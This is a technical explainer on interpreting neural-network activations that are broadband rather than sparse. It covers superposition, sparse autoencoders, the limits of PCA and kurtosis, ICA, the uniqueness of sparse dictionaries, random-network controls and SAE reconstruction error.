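# Interpreting neural networks whose representations are broadband rather than sparse

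## What are sparse, low-rank and broadband representations?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs, in enough detail for a person to follow the steps. A network such as a language model works with long lists of numbers that change from layer to layer, and an explanation has to begin by splitting those lists into meaningful parts. Most current methods assume that the representation is sparse, meaning that the network has a very large stock of parts but uses only a few of them for any one input. A representation is low-rank if the whole stock is small, so that the same few parts account for every input. It is broadband if the numbers spread over many parts whichever parts one picks, so that no short description works. The term "broadband" comes from signal processing. Most interpretability papers use "dense" instead, but that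 word has at least two other meanings.

### Activations, bases and features

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer has a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, this vector has 768 entries. Every layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream.

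An activation is then a vector in a space of 768 dimensions. A basis for that space is a set of 768 directions that combine to give any vector in exactly one way, and the amounts required are the vector's coordinates. If the directions in each basis are perpendicular and have unit length, changing from one basis to another is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, so the coordinates change but lengths and angles don't. A dictionary is a less restricted list of directions, which may contain many thousands in the same 768 dimensions. Infinitely many combinations of these directions now give the same vector, and one can search for the combination that uses the fewest.

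A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Pinning the word down is harder than it looks. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider "any function of the input" and "any property a human can understand", and end up preferring "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron", a definition they admit is slightly circular. Their linear representation hypothesis gives each feature i a direction wᵢ, and makes the activation a weighted sum:

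x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here fᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present. The fᵢ may be very complicated functions of the text; only the last step, from feature values to activation, is linear. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) later pointed out that this formulation combined two claims: that each feature occupies a single dimension, and that features add and scale as vectors do. Chris Olah, who wrote the note, thought the second claim mattered far more and was willing to let a feature occupy a plane or a curved surface.

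Neither claim limits how many of the fᵢ are nonzero at once. A network could satisfy the linear representation hypothesis with every feature active on every token. Sparsity is a further assumption, introduced with superposition.

### Superposition

An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that reading one feature also picks up a little of every active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

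Storing more features than dimensions loses little information when the features are rare. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two independent yes-or-no features, each present with probability p, stored in the single number h = f₁ − f₂. A later layer can recover f₁ by applying a ReLU, which passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, to h, and can recover f₂ by applying it to −h. This works unless both features are present, when they cancel and h is zero. The readout captures a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 99% at p = 0.01, 57% at p = 0.3 and zero at p = 0.5. A purely linear readout captures half at every p.

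Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence in small networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network represented only the two most important. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for finding the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, does nearly the same thing. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

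### The sparse autoencoder

In a trained language model nobody knows the feature directions in advance. The usual tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that takes in an activation x and tries to rebuild it from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. It has an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(W(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The vector z has M entries, usually many times more than x has. The columns of the matrix D are the dictionary directions, and W, b and c are further learned weights and offsets. Each entry of z, together with its column of D, is a latent. The neutral word is useful because it remains an open question whether a given latent corresponds to a feature of the network. Training minimises

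‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

where the first term is the reconstruction error, S is a penalty on codes with many active latents, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two.

The early SAEs for language models used a ReLU for σ and the L1 norm for S, which here is the sum of the latent values. L1 provides a usable gradient for training, but it penalises a latent's size as well as its presence. For a single latent whose correct value is a, minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2, so every active latent comes out too small. Training can also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking z and lengthening the columns of D to compensate. Implementers prevent this by constraining the columns to unit length.

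Two later designs avoid the L1 penalty. The TopK version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted at OpenAI, keeps the k largest entries of z, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. The JumpReLU version of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent its own learned threshold θ:

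JumpReLU(u) = u if u > θ, and 0 otherwise

JumpReLU's penalty is the number of active latents. This number changes in jumps as the threshold θ changes, so it has no useful gradient on any single input. But its average over many inputs varies smoothly, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope of that average from the inputs whose values land close to θ. JumpReLU can use more latents for a complicated token, whereas TopK uses k for every token.

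Researchers judge an SAE by two numbers above all. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. The fraction of variance unexplained is

FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

with x̄ the mean activation. An FVU of 0 is perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than guessing the mean every time. Neither number means much alone, and the pair still needs the dictionary size M beside it. As Gao and colleagues remark in a footnote, an infinitely wide SAE could rebuild any activation from a single latent, by filling the space so thickly with directions that one of them always points the right way, and it would reveal nothing. It is also no evidence of sparsity that an SAE outputs a sparse code, because its design allows nothing else. The evidence lies in how much error remains at a given L0 and M.

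### Three meanings of "dense", and low rank

Sometimes "dense" describes an activation whose energy spreads over most of its neurons, the coordinates in which the network stores it. This spread can result solely from the choice of coordinates. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features, each on a separate neuron. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular, and rotating them back restores the original code exactly.

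"Dense" can also describe a single latent that is active on a large share of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues find that fewer than 0.06% of the latents in a dictionary of 131,000, or under eighty, are active on more than 10% of tokens. A code can contain dense latents and still be sparse, since a latent that fires on every token adds only one to L0.

A broadband representation is denser than a sparse or low-rank one. A typical activation spreads its energy over many directions in every basis and every dictionary of manageable size that anyone has tried, though a better dictionary could overturn this claim. The limit on dictionary size addresses the footnote about infinitely wide SAEs.

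A representation is low-rank when all activations lie close to the same small subspace, so that r fixed directions are enough to describe them. *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?* (Field, 1994) made a similar contrast between low rank and sparsity. It distinguished "compact" codes, which describe images with fewer numbers and use the same units for every image, from "sparse distributed" codes, which keep the full number of dimensions but use few of them for any one image. In a sparse distributed code, all units are equally likely to respond across the whole class of images, and each is unlikely to respond to any given image. An SAE can learn something closer to a compact code if it is allowed too many active latents. When Gao and colleagues allowed 512 on GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the SAE learned many densely active latents, a solution they compare to principal components.

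### How a rotation hides sparsity

Take the vector (2, 0, 0, 0). A Hadamard rotation in four dimensions replaces the coordinates by half their sums and differences:

y₁ = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/2

y₂ = (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄)/2

y₃ = (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)/2

y₄ = (x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄)/2

The result is (1, 1, 1, 1). Its length is still 2, and applying the same rotation again brings back the original. The participation ratio puts a number on the change:

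PR(x) = (Σxᵢ²)² / Σxᵢ⁴

The participation ratio, (Σxᵢ²)²/Σxᵢ⁴, measures how many coordinates effectively share a vector's energy. A vector with k equal nonzero entries and zeros elsewhere has a ratio of exactly k, whatever the size of those entries. For (2, 0, 0, 0) the ratio is 4²/16 = 1, and for (1, 1, 1, 1) it is 4²/4 = 4. These can be the same vector written in two different orthonormal bases, so whether a vector is sparse depends on the basis. For example, a click in an audio recording is a single spike in time, but its energy covers all frequencies.

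(The same ratio turns up in this literature with other inputs. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) applies it to the lengths of the feature directions in a toy model, to count how many features the model represents. Applied to the variances along the principal components, it estimates rank. Neither quantity is the sparsity of an activation.)

Any single vector is sparse in some basis, since we can choose a basis with an axis along that vector. Calling activations sparse is therefore informative only when the same basis or dictionary must represent a whole population of them sparsely.

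### Two populations that PCA cannot tell apart

We can construct two such populations in 100 dimensions. Each spiky vector has one coordinate, chosen at random, equal to +10 or −10 with equal chance, and zeros everywhere else. Each Gaussian vector has an independent standard normal number in every coordinate. A spiky vector has length exactly 10, and a Gaussian vector has length close to 10.

The spiky and Gaussian populations have the same covariance matrix, the identity. In the spiky population, each coordinate is nonzero one time in a hundred, and its square is then 100, so its variance is 100 × 1/100 = 1. Two different coordinates are never nonzero together, so their covariance is zero. PCA uses only the covariance matrix, so in both cases it finds 100 directions of equal variance and provides no basis for choosing one set of axes over another.

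The two populations differ in their fourth moment. For a coordinate with mean zero, kurtosis is the average of x⁴ divided by the square of the variance. It is 10,000 × 1/100 = 100 in the spiky population and 3 in a Gaussian one.

In 100 dimensions, too, a Hadamard rotation turns every spiky vector into one whose entries are all +1 or −1. The participation ratio rises from 1 to 100 and the kurtosis falls from 100 to 1, below the Gaussian value. Undoing the rotation restores the original vectors. Rotating the Gaussian population leaves its distribution unchanged, because its probability density is proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2), which depends only on the length of x, and rotations preserve length. In every perpendicular basis, each coordinate therefore has kurtosis 3, and a typical vector has a participation ratio of about 35.

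| Population in 100 dimensions | Kind | Directions that carry variance | Typical participation ratio, as given | Same, in the best basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate at ±10 | sparse | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| The same after a Hadamard rotation | sparse | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Gaussian within a randomly placed 3-dimensional subspace | low-rank | 3 | about 35 | at most 3 |
| Gaussian in all 100 dimensions | broadband | 100 | about 35 | about 35 |

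A dictionary larger than a basis cannot represent the Gaussian sparsely either, at least at any size one could build. Rebuilding it from one active entry with 10% of the variance left over would take roughly 10⁵⁰ directions. Using more active entries helps, but slowly. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with 32 active latents on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise and found that the error scaled as dictionary size to the power −0.04, so doubling the dictionary removed less than 3% of the error. For activations of GPT-2 small, the exponent was about −0.26. Real activations are evidently not pure noise, but this comparison doesn't show how much of them might be.

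PCA misses structure in real data as well. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field computed the principal components of small patches of nature photographs. These components looked identical to those of images with the same energy at each spatial frequency but scrambled phases, even though scrambling the phases destroys every edge.

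Kurtosis can miss sparsity when an activation is the sum of many active features in overlapping directions. Each coordinate then adds up many small contributions, so by the central limit theorem its distribution looks nearly Gaussian. A population can therefore be sparse in a dictionary of 10,000 directions but look dense in the neuron basis or a random basis, and tests on real models have to account for this.

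### What could make a basis natural

If sparsity depends on the basis, we need a reason to prefer one basis over the others. The network's neurons are the obvious candidate. When a layer applies a function such as ReLU to each coordinate separately, rotating the coordinates would change what the network computes, so Elhage and colleagues call these coordinates a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because we could multiply it by any invertible matrix, multiply the weights that read from it by the inverse, and have the same model in different coordinates. Even a privileged basis only encourages features to align with neurons, and superposition works against that alignment.

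The statistics of the data may also distinguish one basis from others. The spiky population has such a basis, whose axes give a kurtosis of 100, but the Gaussian does not.

A natural basis can also be defined by what later layers use. A neuron in the next layer responds to the activation along the direction given by its weights, and that direction matters to the computation even if the activations form a perfectly round Gaussian cloud. Conversely, a direction can have high variance that no later layer uses. Shi and colleagues report a case from work by Braun and colleagues in 2024, in which an SAE trained to reconstruct activations used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction. When the training objective also included the effect on the model's output and on later activations, the SAE used two. Replacing the component along that direction with values from other inputs,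 after the first token, barely changed the output. The natural basis by statistics and the natural basis by use can therefore be quite different, and "broadband" as defined here refers to statistics.

### How sparsity became the standard assumption

Sparse coding began as a theory of vision. Field measured 55 natural scenes and found that the kurtosis of filter responses peaked when the filters had about the bandwidth of cells in the mammalian visual cortex. Two years later Olshausen and Field turned the idea into a learning algorithm. Its loss had the same form as the SAE loss, squared reconstruction error plus a penalty Σ S(aᵢ) on the code's coefficients aᵢ. One of their choices for S was log(1 + a²), which gives a penalty of 1.61 for (2, 0, 0, 0) and 2.77 for (1, 1, 1, 1), a rotated copy with the same length. The algorithm learned 192 small patterns from ten photographs of the American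 northwest, and most were localised, oriented edges much like the receptive fields of cortical cells. The coefficients had a kurtosis of 20, and the reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance.

Before any learning, with random patterns, the coefficients already had a kurtosis of 7, because the penalty pushes small coefficients towards zero. The structure of the images accounts for only the rise from 7 to 20. Whenever sparsity is measured in the output of a sparsifying method, some of it may come from the method. Olshausen and Field also tested their algorithm on artificial images with sparse components planted in them, and it recovered the components.

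*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) extended the scheme to codes with more elements than the input has dimensions, as happens in superposition. The primer in *Position* (2025) traces SAEs to early-2010s work on images, including handwritten digits, where the latents again corresponded to edges.

Elhage and colleagues applied the same assumption to the inside of neural networks. They had no ground truth for features, so they made synthetic data with sparse features, arguing that most features of the world are rare. For example, most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, and most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King. The argument is convincing for features like these, but less convincing for quantities that have some value at every token, such as the token's position in the text. They also said it was very unclear what would generalise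 from their toy models to real networks.

Assuming sparsity also had practical advantages. When there are more features than dimensions, recovering the features depends on sparsity, as does the mathematics of compressed sensing, which reconstructs signals from too few measurements. A person can also read a short list of active latents. The early results were good. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported latents that were easier to interpret than those of comparable methods. It also raised the hope of "enumerative safety", a complete list of a model's features that would allow a guarantee against dangerous behaviour such as deception. By mid-2024, Gao and colleagues had trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and Anthropic had extracted 13 million features from one of its Claude models. Anthropic suspected that at least a hundred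 times as many remained, too rare to find. Olah called these "dark matter", a term borrowed from astronomy.

On that view, a larger SAE would find whatever a smaller one misses. That may be true for small coffee shops in San Francisco, Olah's example, but a larger SAE would not help with a component that behaves like the Gaussian population above. The survey by Shi and colleagues still lists a suitable degree of sparsity among the conditions that a recovery method needs and that researchers have to test. It also cites a 2025 review in which Sharkey and colleagues ask whether the assumptions behind sparse dictionaries are fundamentally valid or merely useful.

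## How can one tell whether activations are sparse in an unknown basis?

Testing whether a network's activations are sparse in some unknown dictionary requires searching for that dictionary. The search can fail even if a good dictionary exists, and it can appear to succeed when none does, because a dictionary with enough directions gives a passable sparse approximation to almost anything. Experiments have produced both kinds of error, so the useful tests compare activations with data, networks or dictionaries for which the answer is known.

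### Why a failed search proves little

A sum of many sparse features looks almost Gaussian. One measure of the difference is excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3), which is zero for a Gaussian. Suppose k features of equal strength are active on average and their directions are random. Then the activations along a random direction have an excess kurtosis of about 3/k, or 0.15 for k = 20, however many features there are in total.

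Projecting activations onto a feature's exact direction helps surprisingly little. Take 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time. Each feature is active on one token in 160, when it adds 1 to the projection along its own direction. The other active features overlap slightly with that direction, and their interference has a variance of about 0.2, some thirty times the variance due to the feature itself. The excess kurtosis is about 0.27, compared with 0.15 along a random direction. With a million activations the standard error would be about 0.005, so the two values are easy to tell apart once the right direction is known. Finding that direction is much harder. Dictionary learning is NP-hard in general, so practical methods improve an initial guess step by step and can stop at a poor solution.

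Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated data to this recipe, with some variation in feature strength, and gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and L0. TopK found 99.9% of the true directions, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match. The other three were JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which fixes the number of active latents over a batch of tokens instead of for each token) and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of several sizes). These three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. Someone who saw only these three results could easily conclude that a third of the data was noise.

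TopK lost much of its advantage when some features were thousands of times more frequent than others. It then found 43% of the features and the other three found 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Explained variance was about 0.71. The synthetic task may be harder than the real one in one respect, because 20 active features is a lot for 100 dimensions. The same proportion in Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with 2,304 dimensions, would be about 460 active features. But the synthetic features are independent of one another, which makes them easier to separate than real ones.

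A better search can fix some of these failures. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), the dictionaries that SAEs learned were poor by themselves but useful starting points for a slower method that alternated between improving the codes and improving the dictionary. When this method started from a TopK SAE's dictionary, its score for agreement with the true features rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds. From a random dictionary, it started at 0.30 and needed about fifty rounds. Both runs ended at the same optimum, so the SAE had learned a good deal about the directions but stopped before reaching that optimum.

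### Comparing activations with Gaussian noise

An early test came from Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, who wanted a number that would equal k for data with k active features. They fitted a dictionary Φ and codes α by minimising

L = average of (‖x − Φα‖² + λ‖α‖₁)

and then divided out the scale:

L_norm = L / (λ × average largest entry of α)

If the reconstruction is perfect and every token uses k entries of equal size a, the loss is λka and the normalised loss is k. Reconstruction errors increase the normalised loss. On synthetic data, the normalised loss followed the true number of active features up to about 20 and then levelled off. It was also clearly lower for three sparse data sets than for three non-sparse ones. Deng and colleagues warned that it may do worse when features far outnumber dimensions, because the data then start to look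 Gaussian.

They applied it to token embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before it uses any context. The embeddings came from small versions of BERT (a 2018 Google model), the TinyStories models (trained on simple children's stories) and the GPT-2 family. All had a much lower normalised loss than a standard Gaussian. For later layers, they tested only four BERT models, which were sparsest at the first and last layers. The results are evidence that activations in small models of that period aren't pure noise. They can't show how many features are active in a richer model, because a measure that levels off at 20 hardly distinguishes 50 active features from a broadband activation.

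Gao and colleagues measured exponents of −0.26 for GPT-2 small and −0.04 for Gaussian noise, so halving the error takes a dictionary about 14 times as large for GPT-2 small and about 30 million times as large for noise. They suspect that real activations mix components with different amounts of structure, perhaps including some pure noise, which might explain why their curves fit better with a constant error that remains however large the dictionary is. In the fitted law, as described in *The Geometric Wall* (2026), the exponent also depends on the number of active latents (L0), so exponents are comparable only at the same L0.

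Unlike real activations, unstructured noise has the same variance in every direction. An SAE can therefore score better on activations than on the noise control because a few directions hold most of the activations' variance, which is evidence of low rank, not of sparsity. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an extreme case, a vision model in which a single direction holds 96% of the variance. An SAE left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but this error was 34% of the variance outside that direction. A fairer control would be Gaussian noise with the same covariance matrix as the activations. It matches everything that PCA can detect, so any remaining difference must come from sparsity or some other higher-order structure.

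### Looking for non-Gaussian directions

Independent component analysis (ICA) first whitens the activations, meaning that it rotates them to their principal components and rescales each component to variance 1. The covariance matrix is then the identity, so PCA can no longer distinguish one direction from another. ICA then looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible. The usual algorithm, FastICA, averages log cosh(s) over the values s of each coordinate and looks for the rotation at which these averages differ most from the Gaussian value. For large s, log cosh(s) grows in proportion to |s|, so a few extreme tokens affect the average much less than they affect kurtosis, which depends on s⁴. ICA would recover the original axes from the earlier population of Hadamard-rotated spikes, but every rotation would score equally well on the Gaussian population.

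*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) fitted ICA to a million activations per layer from GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. Plain FastICA converged on only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers. Scaling every activation to unit length, and accepting a layer once 95% of its components had converged, raised this to 10. In all three models, activations were close to Gaussian along random directions, less so along SAE directions, and least so along ICA directions. The ICA result was expected, since ICA selects directions for being non-Gaussian. The SAE result is more informative, because SAE training does not use any measure of Gaussianity.

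Heavy tails can arise without any sparse features if whole activations are larger on some tokens than on others. But then random directions would have heavy tails too, and scaling each activation to unit length removes the effect. A search over directions will also find some excess kurtosis in pure noise. If a direction points at one of a million Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, the excess kurtosis along it rises by about d²/1,000,000, which is 0.6 for GPT-2 small and about 5 for Gemma. The components that Liu and Han describe in detail have values from 23 to 298, far too high to come from searching through noise.

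Human annotators could also confidently label 127 of 150 randomly sampled components, including ones for the word "after", scientific citations and the language of gaming. But ICA returns at most as many components as there are dimensions, so it can't recover the full dictionary when features are in superposition. It also favours local patterns. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context to activate, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. A search for high kurtosis is therefore most likely to miss features that depend on a long stretch of text or are active through most of it.

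### When a sparse dictionary is unique

If two very different dictionaries described the same activations equally well, it would be hard to maintain that either was the right one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, proved that under strong assumptions this can't happen. They postulate M directions of unit length, the columns of a matrix A, and for every input x a code z(x) with no negative entries and at most K positive ones, such that the activation is exactly

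f(x) = A z(x)

Combinations of up to 2K directions must also not come close to cancelling. That is, for some fixed γ > 0, every vector v with at most 2K nonzero entries must satisfy ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖. This makes the code recoverable from the activation. If two different codes with at most K nonzero entries each gave the same activation, A would send their difference to zero, which the condition forbids because the difference has at most 2K nonzero entries.

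The last assumption, richness, is that for every choice of K features, some inputs use only those features, in proportions so varied that no finite collection of smaller subspaces contains all the resulting codes. Under these assumptions, any dictionary that meets the same conditions, has the same M and K, and reproduces every activation exactly must be A with its columns reordered. No exact dictionary can represent every activation with fewer than K nonzero entries, and one with fewer than M directions requires at least 2K for some inputs.

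Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until a tree appears without a sidewalk. Describing that tree takes "sidewalktree" plus a second invented word to indicate that the sidewalk is missing. Richness guarantees that the lone tree will appear. No corpus literally satisfies this condition, because 4,096 features taken 32 at a time already give about 10⁸⁰ combinations.

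Peng and colleagues' theorem is compatible with a result that seems to contradict it. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that an SAE can bring its reconstruction loss almost to zero without recovering a single true feature, even when the features are perfectly linear and very sparse. If only one latent is active for an isolated feature and the reconstruction is perfect, the latent's direction must be the feature's direction. A dictionary that misses every feature must therefore use at least two latents for each one, which makes its codes longer than necessary. Peng and colleagues' theorem compares only dictionaries with short codes. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't identify the features by itself, but it might when the codes are as short as possible.

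Proving that a sparse dictionary would be unique doesn't show that one exists for any real model. To get testable predictions, Peng and colleagues also proved a result for dictionaries that are only approximate and too small to hold every feature. If such a dictionary comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error, and the data are regular enough, it recovers every feature that occurs sufficiently more often than all the omitted features combined. Small SAEs should then share many features with larger ones, and SAEs trained on different texts should share the features common in both.

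The tests used two embedding models, from Google and NVIDIA, that turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in all five larger SAEs, which had up to 131,072 latents. Random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so these matches are not coincidences. Between SAEs trained on different data, 26–59% of the directions matched, compared with at most 15% of principal components. PCA is a weak comparison because principal components with similar variances can rotate into one another after a small change in the data. SAEs trained on Gaussian noise with each data set's covariance would be a stricter comparison.

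Some features, such as "begins with the letter a", disappeared in medium-sized SAEs and returned in the largest, as the theory predicts. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs more active latents, the features no longer disappeared at medium sizes. An SAE can therefore miss a feature because of the chosen L0, the number of latents active at once.

These results are encouraging for embedding models, but Peng and colleagues leave the residual stream of a language model to future work. SAE features are also not always this stable. In the vision model studied in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs that differed only in their random seed shared 29% of their features at the same threshold of 0.7.

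### SAEs for networks that have learned nothing

SAE latents often make sense to people, and researchers have taken this as evidence that SAEs find real features. Automated interpretability scores a latent by having one language model describe it from passages where it is active and a second use the description to predict where else it is active.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. The automated interpretability scores were often similar, especially for the larger models. As a further control, they replaced each token's embedding in a trained Pythia model with a freshly sampled Gaussian vector. The scores were then barely above chance, and the SAEs often explained far less of the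 variance.

A random network has learned nothing, but its input is already extremely sparse, with exactly one token out of about 50,000 at each position. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers preserve or even increase this sparsity, though they leave the mechanism open. If they are right, the SAEs are correct that the random networks' activations are sparse. The experiment then gives a reason to doubt that a readable latent is something the network learned, but no reason to doubt that trained networks are sparse. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, other interpretability researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to the scoring procedure.

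Heap and colleagues did distinguish trained networks from random ones with a different measurement, the entropy of each latent's activation over tokens, which reflects how many distinct tokens the latent responds to. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In models with random weights it tended to stay low, and latents responded to one token or a handful.

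Chess separates trained from random transformers even more clearly, because the correct features are known. Shi and colleagues review a 2024 experiment in which Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a transformer that had learned from records of chess games, then tried to read the positions of the pieces from the latents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the SAEs scored 0.85, while SAEs for a random transformer scored 0.01. Simple linear classifiers trained on the activations scored 0.98, so the SAEs had lost some of the information. The score can also be misleadingly high. At the first layer, where the model represented little about the board, it was 0.52, but it fell to 0.01 when the experimenters excluded pieces still on their starting squares.

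### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They froze the dictionary directions at their random starting values in one control and the encoder weights in another. In a third, the "soft-frozen" control, the directions could move but kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. Training adjusted everything else.

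The controls came close to ordinary SAEs on three popular measures. Automated interpretability was 0.87 against 0.90. Sparse probing, which tries to detect a concept such as sentiment from a single latent, was 0.69 against 0.72. Causal editing, which swaps latents to change one fact about Paris while leaving others alone, was 0.73 against 0.72. No single control achieved all three scores, since the probing score came from fixed random directions and the editing score from the soft-frozen ones. With 73,728 latents to choose from, it isn't surprising that one happens to track sentiment.

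The soft-frozen control is less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability of about 10⁻³¹⁶ that a given feature lies within the permitted distance of any starting direction. But a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a perpendicular feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas random directions in this space have cosines of about 0.02. When they raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only 0.31 with a perpendicular feature, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69. It was 0.43 when the directions couldn't move at all, so a small learned component evidently accounts for much of the explained variance.

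Near-ties between trained and random dictionaries can also reflect weak tests. Chanin audited the standard SAE benchmark in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found that two of its measures should not be used and that the others were noisier than researchers had assumed. Shi and colleagues report that, on synthetic data, single-latent probing was more than 99% accurate for dictionaries whose average cosine with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Makelov and colleagues used a more demanding test, editing a few latents in GPT-2 small to change which person the model would name at the end of a sentence. A dictionary frozen at its random starting values did markedly worse than trained ones.

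Explained variance also favoured the trained SAE in all 30 comparisons that Korznikov and colleagues made, against 21 for probing and 20 for editing. To interpret it, one has to know how much a random dictionary explains. Take any vector in n dimensions, pick the k best-aligned out of m random directions, and let c² be their average squared cosine with the vector. The best fit captures a share of about

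q / (1 + q), where q = [n/(n − k)] × k c² / (1 − c²)

For 20 out of 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, c² is about 0.08 and the share is 68%. This holds for any vector, including Gaussian noise. The three SAEs that explained 67% of the synthetic data while missing its features therefore did no better than random directions.

The frozen dictionary is a useful control for this reason. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to Tessera, a model that summarises satellite observations. Sixteen directions chosen from 1,024 random ones explained 54% of the variance, about the same as sixteen principal components. A trained SAE with sixteen active latents explained 91.6%, so its advantage came from the directions it had learned.

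For Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active latents out of 73,728, the formula gives 43%, which matches what Korznikov and colleagues measured for a BatchTopK SAE with fixed random directions. When they drew the random directions from a Gaussian with the covariance of the activations, the figure rose to 57%. The fully trained SAE explained 85%. The increase from 57% to 85% is the best available estimate of what sparse structure contributes here, but it is probably too high, because training would improve the dictionary somewhat even on Gaussian noise with that covariance.

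## What do sparse autoencoders leave unexplained, and why?

The fully trained SAE in the last comparison explained 85% of the variance of Gemma 2 2B's activations. The other 15% is the obvious place to look for broadband structure, because an SAE should fail to reconstruct a dense component. But SAEs can also fail because they are too small, settle on a poor solution, or use straight directions to approximate a curve. Researchers have had limited success so far in working out how much of the error comes from each cause.

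### Two kinds of dark matter

In July 2024, Olah used the "dark matter" of neural networks to mean features too rare to find. He suggested that better dictionary learning would uncover rarer features, but that many might stay out of reach. Claude had learned who Olah was, for example, but Anthropic's researchers were far from extracting a "Chris Olah" feature. He also thought there might be very many features for memorised text. Features this rare would be even sparser than the ones SAEs have found, so they are not evidence against sparsity.

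Later papers use the term for the reconstruction error,

e(x) = x − SAE(x)

which anyone can compute for any token. Rare features contribute to this error, but not much individually. If a feature has strength s and is active on a fraction p of tokens, leaving it out adds about ps² to the average squared error, so a feature that appears once in a million tokens hardly matters. Rare features can account for a large error only if there are so many that a typical token contains several of them. The error also includes everything else that the SAE gets wrong, and any dense component of the activations would be part of it.

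### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) give the most detailed study of the reconstruction error in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They used 329 ready-made SAEs from the open collections Gemma Scope (for Gemma 2 2B and 9B) and Llama Scope (for Llama 3.1 8B). From 300 passages of 1,024 tokens, they dropped the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct, and kept about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

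One regression predicted the squared length of the error from the activation:

‖e(x)‖² ≈ a·x + constant

Predicting the error from the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variance, with the lowest values in the first few and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the activation's length, the number of active latents or the model's own loss on the token, did much worse. The token's identity predicted the error better than the activation did only in the first few layers.

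Another regression predicted the whole error vector:

e(x) ≈ Bx + constant

Here the R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 and was lower for SAEs with more latents or a higher L0. Shi and colleagues point out that this R² is an average over coordinates with different variances, so it isn't exactly the share of the total error that the regression explains. Engels and colleagues call the predicted vector the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error.

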